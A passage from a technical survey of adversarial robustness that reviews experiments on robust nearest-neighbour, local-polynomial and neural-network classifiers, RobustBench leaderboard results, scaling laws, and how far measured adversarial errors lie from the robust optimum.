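On the clean data the classes are more than 0.2 apart, so the optimum is 1, and the nearest-neighbour rule approaches it. The histogram rule does no better than predicting "negative" everywhere. The clean crescents are curves with no thickness, so once the cells are small, every positive input is right next to empty cells, where the rule predicts "negative".

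Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri did not report the optimum for the noisy data. The histogram's 0.7 is below the optimum, because the nearest-neighbour rule does better on the same distribution, but the experiment does not show whether 0.8 is the best possible value. By the theorem, a rule pruned at radius 0.1 and attacked at 0.09 should eventually do at least as well as A\*(0.1). The share of training points that survive pruning would have been an easy, slightly optimistic estimate of A\*(0.1).

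### Two circles with noisy labels

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021) run a test in which the optimum is known. Positives lie on a circle of radius 1 around the origin, and negatives on a circle of radius 0.2 around the point (0.5, 0). The larger circle has 70% of the inputs. Each label is wrong with probability 0.2, so the Bayes classifier has an accuracy of 0.8.

The test uses the adaptive regions V(x, κ), which are larger where the classes are further apart. The two circles are 0.3 apart on the right and 1.3 apart on the left, so the regions extend towards the other circle by these distances:

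| κ | From (1, 0) | From (−1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.43 |

With the exponential kernel e^(−u), astuteness approached 0.8 for all three values of κ, more slowly for the larger ones. To check each region, the researchers searched a grid with spacing 0.01 and bounded how much the vote could change between grid points.

Each plotted value is an average over three trials of 20 test inputs each. If the true astuteness is 0.8, an average over 60 independent inputs has a standard error of about 0.05, which is too large to tell 0.8 from 0.75. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri wanted only to verify rough convergence, and the sample is large enough for that.

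The target was the neighbourhood-preserving Bayes classifier, but the result also applies to any fixed attack radius r below 0.1. For each such r, every region with κ = 0.5 contains all points within r of its input. No classifier can have an astuteness above 0.8 on this distribution, so a rule that reaches 0.8 on these regions is also robustly optimal at these radii.

With the polynomial kernel 1/(1 + u²), ordinary accuracy appeared to converge but astuteness did not, and astuteness was worse for larger κ. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri point out that this kernel decays too slowly for their theorem. However, the two rules also had different bandwidths, 1/(10√(log n)) for the exponential kernel and 1/(10n^(1/3)) for the polynomial one. At n = 1,000, these are 0.038 and 0.010, which make the weighted vote on the larger circle about as reliable as a plain vote among 17 points for the exponential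 rule and 7 for the polynomial rule. With a fifth of the labels wrong, a vote among 7 points fails about 3% of the time, which leaves many misclassified spots for an adversary to find.

We can also calculate the polynomial rule's limit as n tends to infinity. For small h, its weights are proportional to 1/u², and averaging 1/u² over each circle gives a simple formula. In the limit, the rule predicts "negative" inside a disc of radius 0.525 around (0.35, 0) and "positive" outside it. For κ up to 0.5, these predictions are correct throughout every region, so the astuteness should eventually reach 0.8 for this kernel too. At κ = 0.6, the region around the negative input (0.3, 0) extends beyond the disc, so more data would not help. The poor results in the plots therefore probably come from the small bandwidth at the sample sizes tested, and testing the effect of the kernel's slow decay would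 require a larger κ.

### ALPHA against four other methods

Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran simulations of ALPHA, their local polynomial method. Inputs were uniform on an interval or a square, η was a known formula, and they averaged each result over 100 replications. The attack radius ranged from 0 to 0.08.

The main comparison, with 200, 400 and 600 training points in two dimensions, included four other methods:

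- k-nearest neighbours after adversarial pruning
- the robust 1-nearest-neighbour rule of Wang and colleagues
- PGD adversarial training of a neural network, which searches for the worst nearby input by repeated gradient steps
- TRADES, which trains a neural network on the ordinary loss plus a penalty for predictions that change under attack.

ALPHA had lower adversarial risk than all four at small to moderate radii, for all three sample sizes. At larger radii, Zhang and colleagues describe it only as competitive.

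They compare the methods with one another, but we can calculate the optimum from their formula,

η(x₁, x₂) = 1/2 + ((1 + x₂)/4) · sign(cos 3πx₁) · |cos 3πx₁|^(1/2).

The Bayes classifier divides the square into four vertical stripes, with boundaries at x₁ = 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6. Keeping all three boundaries is optimal up to about r = 0.05. For larger r, the optimal classifier removes stripes, first where x₂ is small and the labels are noisiest.

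| Attack radius r | Lowest adversarial risk R\*(r) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 |
| 0.02 | 0.287 |
| 0.05 | 0.415 |
| 0.08 | 0.500 |

At r = 0.08, a classifier that gives every input the same label is optimal to three decimal places. Any method that smooths the stripes away completely does as well as possible there, which may explain why ALPHA has no clear lead at large radii.

Zhang and colleagues tested their own method, ALPHA, on a distribution they chose. The distribution suits ALPHA because its formula is rough in the first coordinate and smooth in the second, and ALPHA can use boxes that are narrow in one direction and long in the other. In a separate simulation with a similar formula, allowing such boxes noticeably lowered the risk at small radii compared with square boxes. Six hundred points is also very little data for a neural network. The experiment supports ALPHA for small samples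 in the plane, but it gives little evidence about which method gets closest to the optimum as n grows.

In another simulation, with 400 points on an interval and an η that crosses 1/2 once, Zhang and colleagues compared choosing the box size by adversarial errors with choosing it by ordinary errors. The adversarial choice's advantage under attack grew as r increased, and its ordinary error rose only modestly. The classifiers chosen by ordinary errors had far more inputs near a label change.

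Another simulation, with 3,000 points, examined how much robustness reduces ordinary accuracy. Here η is below 1/2 to the left of x = 0.25 and above it to the right, except for two dips around 0.5 and 0.75, each about 0.1 wide. Classifying both dips as positive raises the ordinary error by about 0.048, and classifying every point as positive raises it by about 0.080. We calculate that the robust optimum at r = 0.02 classifies both dips as positive but keeps the boundary at 0.25. At r = 0.04 and r = 0.08, it classifies every point as positive.

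Zhang and colleagues capped the ordinary excess risk at values from 0.02 to 0.1. For each cap, they used the known distribution to pick the fitted classifier with the lowest adversarial risk. The adversarial excess risk was nearly constant for tight caps, fell over an intermediate range, and then levelled off. Their theorem predicts this pattern. The levelling off also fits the calculation, since a cap above 0.080 allows the optimal classifier at all three radii.

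### Images drawn from a known distribution

Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, ran this kind of test on images. They took two classes of real images, such as smiling and non-smiling faces, and fitted a mixture of normal distributions to each class. Each normal distribution is concentrated near a plane of 10 dimensions for faces or 6 for handwritten digits. They then sampled new images from the mixtures for training and testing. Because they had a formula for both densities, they could compute the Bayes classifier exactly. They built 12 datasets of faces and 3 of digits this way.

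The samples are somewhat blurred but fairly realistic. On five of the face tasks, networks trained on sampled images were on average 5 percentage points less accurate on real photographs than networks trained on real photographs.

The Bayes classifier's robustness depends on the noise around the planes. Richardson and Weiss proved that if this noise is equally small for every plane, the Bayes classifier resists almost any perturbation shorter than half the distance between the classes' planes, whatever the number of pixels. If one class has a component with much more noise, the other class's inputs can lie extremely close to the Bayes classifier's decision boundary. In the male/female dataset, fooling the Bayes classifier required changing an image by an average Euclidean distance of 3.3 when the noise was equal and 0.9 when a noisy component was added. For these face images, a change below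 1.5 is almost invisible, and a change of about 3 is obvious.

Richardson and Weiss then trained convolutional neural networks, the standard type of image classifier at the time, on the 15 datasets with equal noise. For comparison, they also trained support vector machines (SVMs), which look for a boundary far from the training points. The table gives the average change needed to fool each classifier on three of the datasets:

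| Dataset | Bayes classifier | Convolutional network | Linear SVM | SVM with Gaussian kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling or not | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Eyeglasses or not | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.39 |
| Digits 0 and 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.69 |

The networks classified 98% to 100% of unaltered test images correctly, yet on all 15 datasets they were easier to fool than the Bayes classifier. The difference was largest for faces. Making the networks wider or deeper did not help, nor did increasing the training set to a million images.

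These networks were trained in the ordinary way. When the classes are far apart, almost no data lies between them, so a network can have nearly perfect accuracy wherever its boundary falls in the gap. Robust classifiers clearly exist here, and the SVM with a Gaussian kernel, trained on the same data, was much more robust than the networks, although its accuracy on the face datasets averaged only 95%.

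Richardson and Weiss also trained networks with TRADES at several penalty strengths. Only one setting gave a robust network, and its accuracy was significantly lower than that of the Bayes classifier or the Gaussian-kernel SVM. The convex loss is unlikely to explain this, because such losses are adversarially consistent when the classes are more than 2r apart, and these classes nearly meet that condition for small r. The remaining possible causes are the numerical search, the finite sample, the network's architecture, and a training radius too large for the data, but the experiment doesn't separate them.

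The distances in the table are upper bounds, because the attacks that produced them may miss a closer misclassified point. Theory provides a check for the Bayes classifier but not for the SVM. In the male/female dataset, test images were on average 6.2 away from the nearest plane of the other class, which puts the boundary about 3.1 away, close to the measured 3.3. The Bayes classifier shows that a robust and accurate classifier exists, but it doesn't give the exact value of R\*(r).

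The final version by Richardson and Weiss appeared in 2021. It used networks that are small by current standards and tested only one form of adversarial training, so its results describe the methods of that time.

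## Trained neural networks and real data

Richardson and Weiss could compare their networks with an exact Bayes classifier because they drew the images from a known distribution. The distribution of real photographs or patient data is unknown, so R\*(r) is unknown too. A real dataset also has a fixed size, while robust consistency concerns what happens as the sample size n grows. If a network has an adversarial error of 26% on real images, the lowest possible adversarial error could be 25% or close to 0.

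### Measuring robustness by attack

Even the network's own adversarial risk is hard to measure. If an attack algorithm finds a misclassified point within distance r of a test input, the classifier fails there. If the algorithm finds none, one may still exist. Wang and colleagues point out that we can't measure astuteness directly, as we can accuracy, unless we can certify a lower bound on the robustness radius.

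Experiments therefore usually report robust accuracy, the share of test examples that the classifier still gets right after a particular attack. Apart from sampling error, this is an upper bound on astuteness. Certified accuracy counts only the examples for which a proof shows that the ball contains no misclassified point, so it is a lower bound, again apart from sampling error.

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues give an example with 50 test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. One adversarially trained network classifies 58% of the images correctly after a standard PGD attack, but only 52% after two stronger gradient attacks with the same radius.

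RobustBench, a public leaderboard, scores networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and accepts results from outside attacks that reduce accuracy further. It excludes networks that make random choices, run an optimisation loop for each input or have gradients that are generally zero, because these features often defeat gradient attacks without making the network much more robust.

### Two tests on small datasets

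Wang and colleagues tested their robust 1-nearest-neighbour rule on two real datasets. The Abalone task was to predict from seven physical measurements whether a shellfish was older than 10.5 years, with 500 training and 100 test cases. The MNIST task was to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, with 1,000 training and 500 test images of each digit.

The comparison included the ordinary 1-nearest-neighbour rule and two versions that added attacked copies of the training points to the sample. The main attack moves a test input straight towards the nearest training point with a different label. The printed formula has the sign reversed, which would move the input away from it. A second attack follows the gradient of a kernel classifier fitted to the same data.

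On Abalone, the robust rule beat all the others at every attack radius. On MNIST, it was slightly less accurate at small radii and more accurate at large ones. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of data relative to the dimension, since MNIST has 784 pixels and Abalone has seven measurements. Their tuning may also have contributed, because they chose each method's defence radius to do well against the largest attack.

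Neither attack is certain to find the nearest misclassified point. For a 1-nearest-neighbour rule, an exact search is possible in principle, because the points whose nearest neighbour is a given training point form a polyhedron, and finding the closest point in a polyhedron is a convex problem. With only 100 test cases, the Abalone accuracies also have standard errors of up to 5 percentage points.

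Zhang and colleagues used the Wisconsin breast-cancer data, which has 357 benign and 212 malignant cases. They took three features of the cell nuclei (mean texture, worst area and worst smoothness) and converted each to a rank between 0 and 1. In each of 100 random splits, the methods trained on 80% of the cases at r = 0.08. Zhang and colleagues then averaged the test error over 17 attack radii from 0 to 0.08:

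| Method | Mean test error | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| ALPHA | 0.0635 | 0.0017 |
| PGD adversarial training | 0.0679 | 0.0018 |
| TRADES | 0.0701 | 0.0019 |
| Pruned k-nearest neighbours | 0.0892 | 0.0022 |
| Robust 1-nearest neighbour | 0.0961 | 0.0024 |

ALPHA's advantage over the two neural networks came from the larger radii. ALPHA was on average 0.0044 ahead of PGD training, or half a case in a test set of 114. The standard errors measure variation between splits of the same 569 cases, so they understate the uncertainty about new patients.

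The test ran the same pool of attacks against all five methods, but this doesn't certify any of the errors. It used a single training size and didn't estimate R\*(r), so it ranks the methods but can't show whether any converges to the optimum.

### The best image networks

On CIFAR-10, the usual adversary can change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, a maximum-norm radius of about 0.031. An ordinarily trained network on RobustBench classifies 94.78% of unaltered images correctly, but none after the attack. The highest robust accuracy is 73.71%, from a network in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists that network first. The network's adversarial error is 26.29%, including 6.32 points from images it misclassifies even when they are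 unaltered.

With 10,000 test images, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of about ±0.9 percentage points. The choice of attack can change the measured accuracy by more than that. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) modified the same network to suppress small variations in its internal features and reported 75.28% robust accuracy. RobustBench lists the modified network at 73.10%, below the original network. A more effective attack probably explains the lower figure.

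ImageNet is much larger, with 1,000 classes, and attacks on it usually use half the radius, 4/255. Amini and colleagues give 59.56% as the previous best score and report 62.12% for their own method. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* ranks a different network first, a Swin-L transformer by Xu and colleagues. The best robust accuracy on ImageNet is therefore probably around 60%.

### Robust overfitting and extra data

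The record for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose quickly before it stalled. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trace it from 44% in an early paper on adversarial training to 71% in 2023.

One early obstacle was robust overfitting. Late in adversarial training, the adversarial error on test images starts to rise while the error on training images keeps falling. The usual remedy is to stop training early. On the 2020 RobustBench leaderboard, the network from *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, which used ordinary adversarial training with early stopping, has a robust accuracy of 53.42%. TRADES, which uses a different loss, has 53.08%, though with a narrower network.

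Early stopping can make the optimisation gap R(f̂, r) − R(f₁, r) negative, meaning that the returned classifier f̂ has a lower adversarial risk than the exact minimiser f₁ even though it fits the training objective less well. Robust overfitting occurs as training continues on a fixed sample, so it doesn't contradict robust consistency, which concerns what happens as the sample grows.

More data had a larger effect. These are RobustBench scores for one architecture, WideResNet-70-16, on CIFAR-10:

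| Year | Data added to the CIFAR-10 training set | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | none | 57.14% |
| 2020 | extra real images | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 100 million generated images | 66.10% |
| 2023 | images from a better generator | 70.69% |

The first two rows give the cleanest comparison, a gain of 8.7 points, because they come from the same paper, while the later papers also changed the training method. A ResNet-18, a far smaller network, scored 58.50% when trained with 100 million generated images. This is more than the large network scored without extra data, so lack of data was apparently a bigger problem than network size.

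A generator can produce any number of images, but they follow the generator's distribution. With unlimited generated data, a robustly consistent learner would converge to the robust optimum for that distribution, which may differ from the optimum for real photographs.

### Scaling laws

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how the loss under attack depends on the network, the number of images and their quality. They trained eight networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million images from generators of varying quality. One of their formulas for the loss is

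A/p^a + B/n^b + E,

where p is the number of parameters and n the number of training images. The other letters are fitted numbers, and B and E depend on the quality of the generator. As p and n grow, only E remains.

The fit implies that, with good images, the network and the training set should grow at about the same rate. Bartoldson and colleagues followed this rule and reached 71.59% with 79 million parameters. An earlier leading network reached 70.69% with the same training compute and 267 million parameters.

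With a perfect generator, the formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10^30 operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. Debenedetti and colleagues likewise found that more compute helps adversarial training less than it helps ordinary training.

E is the limit for one family of networks with one loss and one training procedure, so it can include the model-class, surrogate and optimisation gaps as well as the unavoidable risk. The 90% figure is therefore not an estimate of the robust optimum. It is also a long extrapolation from networks that reach 74% at most.

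*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) adversarially trains a pre-trained transformer on different numbers of samples from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. The transformer's robust test error falls as the training set grows. A robustly consistent learner would show this pattern, but so would one whose error levels off well above R\*(r). The attack takes only five gradient steps and uses a radius chosen for the paper, so the errors aren't comparable with RobustBench scores.

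*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that the success rate of attacks falls by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. This success rate is an average over random perturbations, masks and image corruptions, none of which searches for the worst point in a ball, so the trend is weak evidence about adversarial risk.

### How much of the error is unavoidable?

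The optimal-transport bounds hold for every classifier, so they could show how much of the 26.29% is unavoidable. On the CIFAR-10 sample itself, almost none of it is, because *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* found very few images of different classes within 2r of each other.

This doesn't imply that R\*(r) is close to 0, because the classes in a finite sample in 3,072 dimensions can be separated even when the classes in the full distribution aren't. The network's measured error isn't a strict upper bound on R\*(r) either, because the attacks may have missed some failures. For ImageNet, the same study covered only a version with nine broad classes, so it gives no bound for all 1,000 classes.

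If R\*(r) is near 0 on CIFAR-10, the robust optimum also has an ordinary error near 0. Current robust networks have a noticeably higher ordinary error. *VanillaBench* (2026) found that robust CIFAR-10 networks are 4.8 to 7.8 points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinarily trained networks with the same architecture.

García Trillos and García Trillos computed bounds for 200 MNIST images, 50 each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. The bounds rise with the attack radius, and under maximum-norm attacks they rise in steps, because the distances between images cluster around certain values. At small radii, allowing groups of three classes instead of only pairs makes little difference. The bounds for cross-entropy are higher than those for the count of errors, which makes them more useful for judging a network's training loss. But the bounds apply to a distribution of just these 200 images and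 may be far too low for handwritten digits in general.

To look for unavoidable errors, Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team and the language model GPT-4 label the 2,629 attacked images that the best network had got wrong. If people got all the other images right, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. This figure doesn't measure how accurate people would be under attacks designed to fool them, because these attacks were aimed at the network.

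The team classed 727 of the images as invalid, because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or made it look like another class. Without those images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49% and the estimate for people is 96.46%.

The study suggests that the robust optimum at 8/255 may have to label some images differently from the way people see them. But invalid images don't prove that R\*(r) is positive. If an attacked photograph of a horse looks like a dog, a classifier can still label it "horse" without increasing its robust error, unless real photographs of dogs lie within r of the attacked image.

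### Separating the causes

None of these studies measures how much of the 26.29% is due to each of the sample, the model class, the loss and the optimiser. The evidence is clearest for the sample, where training the same architecture with extra real images produced a gain of 8.7 points.

The scaling law comes closest to a separation, because the experiments behind it varied the network and the data independently. For a training run with 10^25 operations, several thousand times as many as the record network used, two versions of the fit predict these losses:

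| Setting | First fit | Second fit |
|---|---|---|
| One of the best existing generators | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| The same generator, unlimited compute | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Perfect generator | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Perfect generator, unlimited compute | 0.48 | 0.52 |

Perfect images would lower the loss more than unlimited compute would in the first fit, and slightly less in the second. In both fits, most of the loss would remain even with perfect images and unlimited compute. These losses mix performance on attacked and unaltered images, so we can't convert them directly into shares of the adversarial error. The remaining loss may be unavoidable, or it may come from the loss function, the optimiser or the type of network, none of which the experiments varied.

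Comparisons between published networks rarely isolate the effect of the model class. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses four ImageNet networks with the same attack radius, but its ResNet-101 had a shorter training schedule than the other three and a different optimiser. A difference in robust accuracy could therefore come from either the architecture or the training.

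The effect of the loss is just as hard to isolate. A direct test would replace the convex loss with a shifted sigmoid or ρ-margin loss and keep the data and network the same. But the non-convex losses are harder to minimise, so a poor result could be due to the optimiser. If the images were sampled from a known distribution, an experimenter could at least enlarge the sample and check whether the network trained with each loss approaches the optimum.
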